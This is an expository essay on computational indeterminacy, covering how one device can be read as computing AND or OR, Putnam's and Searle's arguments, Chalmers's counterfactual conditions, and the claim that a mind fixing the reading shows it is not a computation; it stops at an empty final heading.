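# Whether a mind can single out one interpretation of a symbol system, and whether purpose fixes the intended reading

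## Symbols, interpretations and the computational view of the mind

A digital device passes from one physical state to another, and people treat its states as standing for numbers, letters or truth values. On a small adding machine, for example, the user might take a lit lamp to mean "one" and a dark lamp to mean "zero". The user could adopt the opposite convention without changing the wiring. Philosophers and some physicists disagree about what, if anything, makes one reading the right one. The disagreement matters outside engineering because an influential theory describes the human mind as a computation. If the physical facts about a device don't settle how to read its states, the physical facts about a brain might not settle which computation it carries out. Yet a person who thinks of the number one seems to be thinking of that number and not of zero.

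### Symbols and readings

In ordinary usage a symbol stands for something, but computer scientists sometimes drop that requirement. In *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines a computational symbol as an atom that has no other symbols as parts and is distinct from other atoms. It can stand for something but doesn't have to. The lamp fits this definition before anyone decides what it means, because we can tell lit from dark.

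A symbol system is a set of distinguishable physical tokens with rules for changing them that depend only on the tokens' form. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, used a stricter definition. Among other things, he required explicit rules that are themselves strings of tokens, and a systematic meaning that an interpreter can assign to the whole system, not just a part of it. A thermostat doesn't qualify because, although an observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", no part of it represents that rule. An adding machine with fixed wiring would presumably fail for the same reason. The looser definition is more useful here because the puzzle about readings already arises for such simple devices.

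Syntax concerns how a system's symbols relate to one another, that is, which strings are well formed and which follow from which. Semantics concerns how those symbols relate to a domain that supplies their meanings. Both definitions follow *Implementation is semantic interpretation* (Rapaport, 2005). An interpretation, or reading, assigns meanings to the states of a symbol system.

Logicians have separated symbols from their interpretation since Gottlob Frege, who in 1879 set out deductive reasoning in a formal language. In such a language, one can identify every expression by its shape alone. The intended reading is the interpretation that a designer, user or thinker has in mind, as opposed to others that fit the symbols equally well. A logician may have an intended reading, but the rules of inference do not refer to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational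 Theory of Mind*, a logician who chooses the rules wisely can still rely on them to lead from true premises to true conclusions.

A function pairs each permitted input with one output, and when the inputs are few a table can hold all of it. Suppose that the adding machine has two switches and two lamps, and that its user reads "up" and "dark" as 0, and "down" and "lit" as 1. The machine then adds two one-digit binary numbers (in binary notation, 10 is two):

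| Switches | Lamps | The user's reading |
|---|---|---|
| up, up | dark, dark | 0 + 0 = 00 |
| up, down | dark, lit | 0 + 1 = 01 |
| down, up | dark, lit | 1 + 0 = 01 |
| down, down | lit, dark | 1 + 1 = 10 |

Anyone can check the first two columns by flipping the switches and looking at the lamps. The last column also depends on conventions, such as the one that the left lamp stands for twos. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, use a switch of this kind to introduce their theory of computing. They read up as 0 and down as 1, and note that the opposite mapping would be equally valid.

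A reading can also assign meanings beyond numbers. If the switches record the votes of two people, a lit right-hand lamp means one vote as well as the number one. Shagrir explains in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that the philosopher Frances Egan calls the mapping from a system's inputs and outputs to certain mathematical values the "interpretation function". On her view, the computational theory of the system includes those values but not more specific content, such as votes.

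### How a physical device carries out a computation

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. The simplest account of it goes back to papers the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. On this account, as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computation in Physical Systems*, a system performs a computation when it meets two conditions. First, there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation. Second, for every step of the computation from a state s1 to a state s2, a system in a physical state that maps to s1 goes on to a physical state that maps to s2. The mapping usually assigns many physical states to one computational state. For example, a lamp can have indefinitely many brightnesses, but if the computation has only two states for it, lit and unlit, every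 brightness above some level counts as lit.

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, drew the relation as a square, with abstract objects along the top and physical objects along the bottom. For the sum 1 + 1, the top left corner holds the pair of numbers (1, 1). Down the left side, the user represents this pair by putting both switches down. Along the bottom, current flows and the machine settles with its left lamp lit and its right lamp dark. Up the right side, the user reads the lamps as 10. The top edge is the arithmetic, which leads directly from (1, 1) to 10. The square "commutes" when the machine and the arithmetic give the same result.

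In symbols, let p be the initial physical state and H(p) the state it evolves into. Let R be the relation that takes physical states to the abstract states that represent them, and let C be the abstract computation. The condition is that R(H(p)) and C(R(p)) differ by no more than a tolerance ε. It has to hold for the whole range of inputs the user cares about, because a single correct answer could be luck.

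Often nobody has worked out the top edge, which is why people build computers. In the 2026 paper, Horsman and colleagues describe a user who wants the sum of 01 and 10 but does not calculate it. The user trusts the machine, follows the other three sides instead, and reads off 11. They therefore define computing as using a physical device to predict the outcome of an abstract process. This definition requires a "representational entity" to do the representing on the two vertical sides. It need not be human or conscious, and one of their examples is a bacterium. Rapaport also allows for a user. He says implementation relates at least three things (the implementation, the abstraction and the medium) and arguably one or two more (a cognitive agent and a purpose), but he does not develop that suggestion.

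Without further restrictions, the simple mapping account counts very many physical systems as computing. The encyclopedia's example is a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 are mapped onto 0, and T+1 and T+3 onto 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, like a circuit that keeps reversing a single digit. Many philosophers want to exclude the rock. One way is to require that the mapping would also hold under other conditions. The rock fails this test because at temperature T in the evening it might well have cooled instead. The adding machine passes because, with the switches in other positions, the lamps would have shown the corresponding row of the table.

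The lamp system, however, meets the requirement under either convention, because swapping the meanings of lit and dark does not change what the lamps would have done. Such requirements are therefore much more useful for deciding whether something computes than for deciding what its states represent. Some philosophers add a semantic requirement that only states that already represent something can be computational. The difficulty then becomes explaining what gives those states their content.

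### Computationalism and its older rival

Computationalism is the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. The classical version models the mind on the idealised device Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a finite table of instructions. Computationalists mean the claim literally, though they need not think that anyone could program a mind like a desktop computer. They think the same computational description could be true of neurons, silicon chips, or a contraption of pulleys and levers.

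The identity theory, which philosophers developed in the 1950s, ties the mind more closely to its material by holding that kinds of mental state are kinds of physical brain state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this to the relation between water and H2O, where everything that is water is H2O and vice versa.

Putnam attacked the identity theory in 1967. Pain seems to occur in mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses, whose nervous systems differ considerably, and it seems at least possible in a Martian or a robot with no neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* reduces his argument to two premises: some mental kinds can be realised by distinct physical kinds, and no such mental kind is identical to any one of the physical kinds that can realise it. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any single physical kind.

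The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1969 that identities can be local. A lottery has only one winning number per week, but that number can be 61 one week and 03 the next without contradiction. In the same way, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Lewis's reply saves a modest identity theory, but that theory no longer explains in physical terms what human pain and mollusc pain have in common. Functionalists can explain what they have in common, because they define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, pain is whatever state results from tissue damage and leads a creature to cry out or nurse the wound. Putnam joined functionalism to computationalism by proposing that the relevant pattern of causes and effects is the instruction table of a computing machine.

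In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo (2026) cites the success of artificial systems at reasoning and language tasks, and the fruitfulness of computational models in psychology and neuroscience, as further support for computationalism. The basic questions he lists for anyone who holds the view include how to determine whether a physical system computes and, if it does, which functions it computes.

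A computationalist cannot easily leave the second of these questions unanswered. If being in pain consists in carrying out a particular computation, then there must be a fact about whether a given brain is carrying it out. If that depended on how an observer chose to label the brain's states, so would whether the person was in pain, and nobody believes that reinterpreting someone's neurons can relieve their pain. John Searle held that computation does depend on an observer in this way. How serious the problem is for computationalists depends on what counts as the same computation. The choice of which physical state to label zero and which to label one matters less to those who identify a computation with a pattern of causes than to those who identify it with a function on numbers.

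### Meaning of one's own and meaning on loan

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and in this sense the word has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A belief that the kettle is hot is about the kettle, and is true or false depending on whether the kettle is hot. A desire for tea is about tea, and can be fulfilled or thwarted. Words and diagrams also have intentionality, but apparently in a different way. The ink in a book is about the Napoleonic Wars only because writers and readers use it that way.

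Harnad built his account of symbols on this contrast. He calls meaning intrinsic to a system when it does not derive from anyone else's understanding; other writers call such meaning original. He holds that the meanings in our heads are intrinsic and that the meanings of the symbols in a book are "parasitic" on them. Similarly, the lamp on the adding machine means "one" only because the user reads it that way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes Harnad's problem in similar terms, as how an artificial system could have states that are meaningful independently of the interpretations of outside agents such as humans.

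Harnad illustrated the problem with someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more entries, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Defenders of the symbolic view of mind usually answer that symbols acquire meaning once the system has the right connections to the world. Harnad thought they badly underestimated the work involved, because finding the right connections is close to the whole problem of explaining cognition. He proposed tying the elementary symbols to non-symbolic representations, including learned detectors that pick out, say, horses from the shapes they cast on the retina.

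Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that a computationalist cannot explain how symbols get their meaning. If the mind computes over symbols that already have meaning, the meaning must have been there from the start. If it computes over meaningless symbols, none of its processes is about anything yet, and Müller holds that only a process that is already about something can attach a symbol to a thing. Either way, the computationalist ends up with inborn meaning. The argument relies heavily on the premise about attaching symbols to things. Someone who thinks sensory learning can do this without prior meaning, as Harnad's proposal seems to require, will reject that premise.

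The grounding problem and the lamp puzzle are closely related, but solving one need not solve the other. Harnad asks how symbols come to mean anything, while the lamp puzzle concerns which of several available meanings they have. A theory could establish some connection between a brain state and the world and still allow two incompatible readings of that state.

### The steps of the dispute

The user of the adding machine has one reading in mind, even though the machine fits others. Some philosophers and physicists conclude that a mind settles on a single interpretation, that no computation could do this, and that a mind is therefore not a computation. Some of their opponents deny that changing the labels ever produced a second computation. Others accept that it did but argue that purpose fixes the reading. If the user wants the total of a bill, for example, that aim and the way the switches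 and lamps serve it pick out the reading on which the machine adds. The remaining question is whether a computing system could supply the purpose that fixes its own reading, or whether every purpose in a machine comes from a person, as the meaning of the lamp does.

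## How one device can be read as carrying out many computations

### One gate, two truth tables

Engineers build digital circuits from gates, small components that typically take one or two inputs and give one output. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire's voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high means "true" and low means "false", the gate computes AND, which gives "true" only when both inputs are true. If high means "false" and low means "true", the same gate computes OR, which gives "true" when at least one input is true.

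| Inputs | Output | High read as true: AND | High read as false: OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low, high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high, low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high, high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

The left lamp of the two-switch adding machine behaves like this gate. It lights only when both switches are down, so a user who reads "down" and "lit" as true gets AND, and a user who reads them as false gets OR. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

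Fresco and colleagues call the list of a device's physical inputs and outputs its grounding function. Consistently replacing the physical quantities with symbols such as 0 and 1 produces a labelling. In their view, if two labellings of a grounding function use the same symbols but give different outputs for some input, it is indeterminate which function the device computes. The gate's function is indeterminate in this sense because one labelling takes (0, 1) to 0 and the other takes it to 1. The grounding function is a scientific hypothesis that a voltmeter can refute, so nobody is free to make it up. But no measurement on the gate could refute one of the two labellings without also refuting the other.

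Logicians call AND and OR duals, because swapping every 0 and 1 in the truth table for AND gives the truth table for OR. Some functions are their own duals. NOT is one, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so swapping the values gives the same table. Fresco and colleagues conclude that this kind of indeterminacy does not arise for a NOT gate, or for any circuit built entirely from self-dual parts.

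That conclusion depends on the requirement to label consistently. Suppose someone reads high as true on the input wire of a NOT gate and as false on its output wire. The gate then gives true for true and false for false, so it copies its input. Engineers have a good reason to forbid this, since the output wire of one gate is often the input wire of the next, and a voltage should mean the same thing along the whole wire. That reason does not apply when inputs and outputs are different sorts of thing, such as switches and lamps, because a raised switch is no more like a lit lamp than like a dark one.

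### Three people read one box

In 2021 the physicist Jochen Szangolies described a larger device, a box with four switches and three lamps. Alice reads "down" and "lit" as 1 and "up" and "dark" as 0. She reads the first two switches as a binary number x and the other two as a binary number y, each between 0 and 3. The lamps, from left to right, stand for fours, twos and ones. On her reading, the box computes x + y.

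Bob inverts every label, so that "up" and "dark" mean 1. A two-digit binary number and its inverse always add up to 3 (01 and 10, for instance, are 1 and 2), and a three-digit number and its inverse add up to 7. When Bob reads the switches as x and y, Alice therefore reads them as 3 − x and 3 − y, and the lamps show what she would call the sum of those two numbers. To get Bob's result, we subtract her sum from 7:

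7 − [(3 − x) + (3 − y)] = x + y + 1

Charlie agrees with Alice about which states are 0 and which are 1, but reads the digits of each number in the opposite order, so 01 means two and 011 means six. If the switches are up, down, down, up, the lamps are dark, lit, lit.

| Reader | First number | Second number | Lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 01 = 1 | 10 = 2 | 011 = 3 |
| Bob | 10 = 2 | 01 = 1 | 100 = 4 |
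| Charlie | 10 = 2 | 01 = 1 | 110 = 6 |

Bob and Charlie agree that the inputs are 2 and 1 but disagree about the output, so they must be attributing different functions to the box. Charlie's function has no common name. It maps (0, 1) to 2, (1, 1) to 1, and (3, 3) to 3. It is as definite as addition, and a table of sixteen rows defines it completely.

Bob's extra 1 can be understood as a carried digit. Adders in real computers usually also have an input for a digit carried over from another column. If the box had a fifth switch for a carried digit c, Alice would read it as computing x + y + c. Bob would too, because 7 − [(3 − x) + (3 − y) + (1 − c)] = x + y + c, so the function would be self-dual, like NOT. The actual box behaves like this larger one with the fifth switch stuck in the "up" position, which Alice reads as carrying 0 and Bob as carrying 1.

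A reader can also invert only some of the labels. If someone inverts only the labels of the two switches for the second number, the box computes x + (3 − y), or x − y + 3. If they also read the lamp patterns as the numbers from −3 to 3, instead of 0 to 6, the box subtracts y from x.

### Counting the readings

The box has seven parts with two states each, and a reader can choose independently for each part which state means 1. This gives 2^7 = 128 ways to label the box, each producing a different function. The three lamps are never all lit, so one number is missing from the results, and relabeling any of the lamps changes which number that is. Two readings that give the same function must therefore label every lamp the same way. They must also label every switch the same way, because only one setting of the switches leaves all the lamps dark, and readings that differed on a switch would assign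 that result to different inputs.

A reader could go further and use a codebook that assigns a meaning to each whole pattern of switches or lamps. The codebook could assign the 16 possible pairs of numbers to the 16 switch settings in any order, and the numbers from 0 to 7 to the 8 lamp patterns in any order. The number of functions that result depends on how many inputs share each output. On Alice's reading, one input gives 0, two give 1, three give 2, four give 3, three give 4, two give 5, one gives 6 and none gives 7. A codebook can attach these group sizes to different numbers, but the sizes (4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0) stay the same.

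There are 8!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 5,040 ways to assign the sizes to the eight outputs, where 8! means 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1. For each of these, there are 16!/(4! × 3! × 3! × 2! × 2!) = 16!/3,456 = 6,054,048,000 ways to sort the sixteen inputs into groups of the right sizes. Multiplying the two numbers gives 30,512,401,920,000 functions, or about 3.05 × 10^13.

With sixteen inputs and eight possible outputs for each, there are 8^16 functions, or about 2.8 × 10^14. The codebooks yield roughly one in nine of them, because the box's physical behaviour rules out the rest. For example, no codebook can make the box report the larger of two numbers. Seven of the sixteen pairs have 3 as their larger number, so seven settings of the switches would have to produce the same pattern of lamps, but at most four ever do.

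The larger count is also weaker evidence for indeterminacy than its size suggests, because most of the codebooks follow no rule. A reader would have to look up every entry, and someone with such a list would have little need for the box. Bob's convention is different because anyone could learn it in a few seconds and then use the box to calculate x + y + 1. A few simple readings like his therefore make the best case for indeterminacy. However, both counts assume that the outputs are the numbers from 0 to 7. A reader who may use any numbers has infinitely many functions to choose from.

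### Grouping states and labelling them

Alice, Bob and Charlie agree about which physical states count as the same, since all three ignore small differences in a lamp's brightness. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir point out in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that people can also disagree about how to group the states. Grouping indeterminacy concerns which physical states count as the same symbol, and labelling indeterminacy concerns what the symbols stand for once the states are grouped. They call these "functional" and "interpretative" indeterminacy, and other writers call grouping indeterminacy "abstract".

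Suppose that a fourth reader, Dora, ignores the lamp for ones and treats any two patterns that differ only in that lamp as the same output. If she reads the other two lamps as a two-digit number, the box computes the average of x and y, rounded down. Three inputs give 0, seven give 1, five give 2 and one gives 3. Relabelling cannot change the sizes of these groups, so Dora and Alice must disagree about more than labels.

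Papayannopoulos and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose output voltage is the product of its two input voltages. If we treat each measurable voltage as a separate state, the circuit multiplies. If we group all voltages above 0.5 volts into one state and all those below into another, the same circuit is a logic gate, as long as high inputs stay between 0.8 and 0.9 volts and low ones below 0.5. Two high inputs then give at least 0.64 volts, which is high, and any other combination gives at most 0.45 volts, which is low. Under either grouping, we can still choose how to label the states. The gate can be AND or OR, as before, and the multiplier can be an adder if each voltage represents its own logarithm.

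A device that adds can also be read as multiplying. Suppose a user takes each quantity x in the device to stand for 2^x. When the device adds 1 and 2 to get 3, the user reads the result as 2 × 4 = 8. Slide rules made this labelling indeterminacy useful to engineers. A slide rule adds two lengths, but its makers spaced the markings logarithmically so that the user could read off a product.

The distinction also fits Egan's account of computation. Shagrir notes that Egan has a "realization function", which groups physical states into symbols, as well as an interpretation function, which assigns mathematical values to those symbols. Grouping indeterminacy arises because several realization functions fit the same device, and labelling indeterminacy arises because several interpretation functions fit the same symbols.

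Changing what the symbols mean does not always result in a different computation. In the examples philosophers discuss, the competing readings differ in mathematical or logical content, not merely in whether the numbers stand for votes or apples.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues trace two older problems to leaving these choices unrestricted. Unrestricted labels allow "deviant" encodings, in which the reader does the computation attributed to the machine. For example, suppose a machine prints whatever number it receives. If a reader may take every printed prime to mean "yes" and every other number to mean "no", the machine counts as testing for primes, although somebody must already have found the primes in order to interpret its output. Unrestricted grouping leads to the much-discussed claim that every physical object carries out every computation.

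### Putnam's theorem and Searle's wall

Putnam, who had helped found computationalism, turned against it in the 1980s. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he set out to prove that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system, such as a rock, is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that specifies which state follows which.

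Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, illustrate the idea with a system that passes through eight physical states, S0 to S7, one per minute from 12:00 to 12:07. One reader lets the even-numbered states stand for 1 and the odd-numbered ones for 0, while another lets the first four stand for 1 and the last four for 0.

| | S0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 |
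|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second reading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same method yields any of the 2^8 = 256 strings of eight digits. A machine that produces the second string needs more than two internal states, because a 1 is sometimes followed by another 1 and sometimes by a 0. The eight physical states are enough to represent them.

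Putnam's example was an automaton that alternates between states A and B, going through the sequence ABABABA in seven one-minute stages. He divided the history of an arbitrary system into seven corresponding stages. He defined one physical state, a, as being in the first, third, fifth or seventh stage, and another, b, as being in the second, fourth or sixth. If a stands for A and b for B, the system also goes through ABABABA.

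This works only if the system never returns to the same total state, because otherwise a single physical state might have to stand for both A and B. Putnam argued that ordinary systems meet this condition because radiation from some natural clock always reaches them and changes them slightly. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, doubts that this holds everywhere but accepts it for the sake of argument, since the result would be striking even if it covered only systems that never repeat a state.

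In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He held that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he added, it runs every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle gave no proof that such a pattern exists. According to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996. The proof relies on the generous assumption that each of the computer's registers (the places where it stores numbers) can correspond to different parts of the wall at different times. Copeland did not accept the conclusion, and used the proof to argue that Searle's notion of running a program was too loose.

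If Putnam and Searle are right, computationalism is in serious trouble, because a rock would carry out whatever computation is supposed to be sufficient for a mind and would therefore have one. Shagrir points out a problem for computer science too. Programmers work hard to find faster methods for hard problems and build machines that use them, but on this view any rock already uses all of those methods. Most critics conclude that carrying out a computation must involve more than a match between two sequences of states.

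Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that a deeper problem would remain. He explained this problem by comparing computers with carburettors. One can make a carburettor from brass or steel but not from pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. One could in principle make a computer from pigeons, because it needs only states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s. He concluded that being a 0 or a 1 depends on an observer, unlike a physical feature such as mass. Putnam's rock and Searle's wall thus raise the questions of whether stricter conditions can exclude them and whether those conditions also determine how to read the devices that remain.

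### What Chalmers's conditions remove

Chalmers objects mainly that Putnam matched the rock to only a single run of the automaton. An automaton's table specifies what the machine would do in every state, including states it never enters in a given run. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a state corresponding to each of the automaton's states, and it must be such that if it were in any of them, however it got there, it would go on to the right next one.

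Putnam's rock fails to implement the automaton for two reasons. If a gust of wind had struck it at 12:03, it might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b, so the step from one to the other is not reliable. If the automaton's table also has a rule that C leads to D, but neither state occurs between 12:00 and 12:07, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

Chalmers then shows that a rock would pass if it contained a clock and a dial. A clock here is any part that reliably goes through a long series of different states, and a dial is any part that stays in whichever of many positions someone puts it. With the dial at 1, we match the successive clock states to the automaton's run from state A. With the dial at 2, we match them to its run from state C, and so on until we have covered every state. All the required conditionals now hold, since the clock would have advanced reliably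 whichever position the dial was in. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs.

He takes this to show that automata without inputs are the wrong models for a mind. Such a machine can only go through a fixed series of states from wherever it starts. A videotape of someone's life does the same, whereas the person would have acted differently if things around them had been different.

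Adding inputs rules out the clock and the dial, because the clock would go through the same states whatever the input was. But a device that also records its inputs avoids this problem. Suppose one device always outputs 0, and another works out whether each number it receives is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The two behave identically from the outside. If the simple device has a dial and a part that records every input it has received, each possible history of inputs puts it in a different physical state. We can match that state to whatever state the prime tester would have reached after the same inputs. Under the rules so far, the simple device therefore implements the prime tester, which Chalmers admits is hard to believe.

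His remedy is to describe a computation by the states of its parts instead of by one overall state. He calls the result a combinatorial state automaton. Each part of the automaton must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the table requires for every combination of their states. A record of past inputs no longer helps, because the parts would give wrong results in new combinations unless each also recorded the state of every other part. With three parts, those records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length, and the system would be larger than the known universe.

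This excludes any rock or wall that could actually exist, though not an impossibly large one. Chalmers suspects that he needs a further condition, perhaps that the same causal mechanism should underlie every instance of a given step, but he leaves the details open. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around their memory. Shagrir reports that some critics want stricter rules about which physical states can be grouped together. Shagrir himself concludes that Chalmers has largely answered the arguments about the rock and the wall, and that anyone who still accepts those arguments needs a new proof.

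Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, makes a different objection to the conditions. He defends only the weaker claim that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, meaning the series of states the automaton actually goes through. Chalmers can accept this, since he says Putnam established that much. They disagree about whether a trace could be enough for a mind. Chalmers mentions a thought experiment by Tim Maudlin that supports Bishop. Suppose that part of a conscious system is idle, and someone blocks a connection that would have mattered only if that part had become active. This changes what the system would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that it changes the system's present experience. A computationalist persuaded by this will find it harder to use counterfactual conditions to deny that rocks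 have minds.

### Why AND and OR both survive

Even if Chalmers's conditions are sound, they don't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, just as the simpler counterfactual requirement didn't determine how to read the adding machine's lamps. The gate's inputs cause its output, and each input has its own wire, so both readings also meet the causal and combinatorial conditions.

This holds beyond the example because the conditions concern which physical states would lead to which others. In the gate, a low and a high input produce a low output. One labelling turns this into the rule that 0 and 1 lead to 0, and the other turns it into the rule that 1 and 0 lead to 1. Both rules describe the same physical fact, so they are true or false together. Stricter conditions might disqualify the gate altogether, but they could never disqualify only one labelling.

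The combinatorial condition reduces the number of readings of Alice's box. Suppose it requires each binary digit to have its own switch or lamp. Most of the codebooks then fail, because they make a digit's value depend on several switches or lamps. A reader may still swap 0 and 1 on any switch or lamp and change the order of the digits, which gives 2^4 × 4! = 384 ways to read the switches and 2^3 × 3! = 48 ways to read the lamps, or 18,432 combinations. Each function appears four times, because swapping the two switches that stand for twos, or the two that stand for ones, doesn't change the sum. That leaves 4,608 functions out of 3.05 × 10^13, including Alice's, Bob's and Charlie's.

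Chalmers accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton, and that an observer may choose which of them to describe. He sees no threat in this, because each description is still objectively true or false of a given system. This is a reasonable answer to Putnam, since a complex automaton will fit very few physical systems. It is less helpful for deciding whether the gate computes AND or OR, because both descriptions are objectively true of it. One possible response is that the two labellings describe a single computation.

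Shagrir stresses that these cases have little in common with Putnam's rock. They use ordinary voltage ranges that engineers work with every day, rather than odd collections of unrelated states, so rules about natural grouping do not exclude them either. He adds that grouping can produce the same result without any exchange of labels. For example, a circuit with three voltage levels is AND or OR depending on whether the middle level counts as low or high. By combining such circuits, one could build a machine of any size that implements two equally complex automata at once. Hemmo and Shenker regard this more modest version of Putnam's theorem as uncontroversial.

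Recent work in physics also allows that a system may perform more than one computation. Wolpert and Korbel (2026), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define the computation a system performs in terms of maps between its evolution and that of an abstract machine. They note that the designers of a digital computer know which of its physical features correspond to inputs and outputs, but nobody designed the brain, and it is not obvious in advance how to identify what it computes.

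The gate's own behaviour does not favour AND over OR, but something outside the gate may. Shagrir's 2022 book defends a view of this kind, on which what a device's states represent helps to determine what it computes. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use "indeterminacy" for cases in which there is no fact of the matter about which of several functions a system is computing. The gate alone does not establish indeterminacy in this stronger sense.

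The difficulty is partly practical for neuroscientists, because if the activity of a group of neurons fits some function, it may fit that function's dual equally well. Fresco and colleagues advise researchers to look for further evidence, such as the properties of neighbouring neurons, before settling on either. Researchers could avoid the choice by reporting only that the neurons compute "AND or OR", which would still predict their activity, but Fresco and colleagues think this would end the investigation too soon. They also speculate that brains benefit from the ambiguity, because a single structure could serve several tasks if each task used a different one of its computations.

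## The argument that a mind fixes the reading and so is not a computation

Alice uses her box to add, although it would serve Bob and Charlie equally well for their own functions. Some writers conclude that she contributes something no computing system could. Their argument has four steps:

1. The box alone does not compute one function rather than another.
2. Alice can nevertheless use it to compute exactly x + y.
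3. If Alice and the box together are only a computing system, that larger system is as open to re-reading as the box.
4. Whatever settles the reading is therefore not a computation.

### The box-and-user dilemma

The fullest statement of the last three steps comes from HalfManHalfWit, a poster on the Straight Dope message board, in a thread called *Downloading Your Consciousness Just Before Death*. HalfManHalfWit can use a box like Alice's to compute sums and nothing else, and argued that using it this way either is a computation or is not. If it is not, a mind does something besides computing, and computationalism is false. If it is, the box and the person together form a physical system that computes only sums. But anyone can re-read that system, just as Bob re-reads the box, so no such system exists and computationalism is again false. HalfManHalfWit promised to drop the argument if anyone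 could describe a box that computed only one function.

The argument does not assume that everything depends on interpretation. An observer can attach meanings to the products of digestion, but the stomach digests food regardless of what those meanings are. HalfManHalfWit thought computation was different because changing what the symbols stand for changes which function is computed.

In a later thread, *Why Consciousness is not Computation*, HalfManHalfWit considered four answers to what the box computes. It might compute only addition, but nothing about the box favours addition. It might compute every function that fits, but then almost everything would compute almost everything. It might compute nothing, but then it is hard to see why anyone calls it an adder. HalfManHalfWit preferred the fourth answer, that it computes whatever its user takes it to compute. The second answer is less absurd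 than that objection suggests, because the box's behaviour rules out most functions, and Chalmers's conditions exclude ordinary rocks and walls. But it is compatible with the first step of the argument, since a box that computes many functions does not compute one rather than another.

Szangolies's published version ends by claiming that anyone who explains minds by computation is explaining them by something that already requires a mind. He argued that computers extend their users' minds, and that the box adds only as part of what Alice does with it. The explanation would be circular if all computation depended on a user. But people make boxes to use them, and nobody uses a brain in that way. A computationalist could agree that Alice's mind makes the box an adder and still hold that her brain computes without anyone's help. To rule this out, Szangolies needs the third step, which extends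 what is true of the box to Alice herself.

### Searle's question about the user

Searle argued in 1990 that a computational brain would need someone to interpret it. In his earlier Chinese Room argument, a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters, without understanding Chinese. Searle concluded that syntax is not enough for meaning, and in 1990 he added that physics is not enough for syntax. We might find an object in nature with the shape of a chair, he said, but it would function as a chair only for someone who used it as one. Similarly, he argued, we might find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but the brain would be running the program only if some agent interpreted it that way.

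Searle's argument goes further than the first step of the box argument. HalfManHalfWit accepted that lit and dark are two states of a lamp and asked only what they stand for. Searle denied that physics alone makes anything a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol. His conclusion also differs, since he held that the claim "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, not that it is false.

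The user of an ordinary computer interprets its symbols. Searle therefore asked of the brain, "And who is the user?" The vision scientist David Marr described how the brain turns the flat pattern of light on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the scene. Searle asked who reads that description. If a smaller agent inside the head, a homunculus, reads it, we have to explain how the homunculus understands it, and adding a second homunculus would only postpone the problem.

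The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to eliminate the homunculus by dividing its work among simpler ones. Searle illustrated the idea with a machine that multiplies 6 by 8. One level down, the machine only adds 6 repeatedly. Below that, it converts the numbers to binary and follows simple rules for the digits. At the bottom are switches that change 0s to 1s and 1s to 0s, which takes no intelligence. Searle replied that somebody must still treat the states of the switches as 0s and 1s. Dividing the work explains how unintelligent parts can do something intelligent, but not what makes their states symbols.

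He was right that these are different problems. But a switch at the bottom needs no reader. It only has to respond differently to two states of its neighbour, and it does so whether or not anyone calls them 0 and 1. The homunculus objection is therefore effective against a theory on which someone must read the brain's symbols before they can have any effect. Even without a homunculus, a computationalist still faces the problem the box raises, and has to explain why the machine multiplies when an observer could read it as doing something else.

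Searle made an exception for a person who consciously works through a long division. Such a person really is following rules, and the rules help explain what the person does. He thought this was not true of a calculator or of nonconscious processes in the brain. The exception resembles the second step of the box argument, because in both cases a conscious person carries out one definite computation, however an onlooker interprets it.

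### What it takes to use the box for addition

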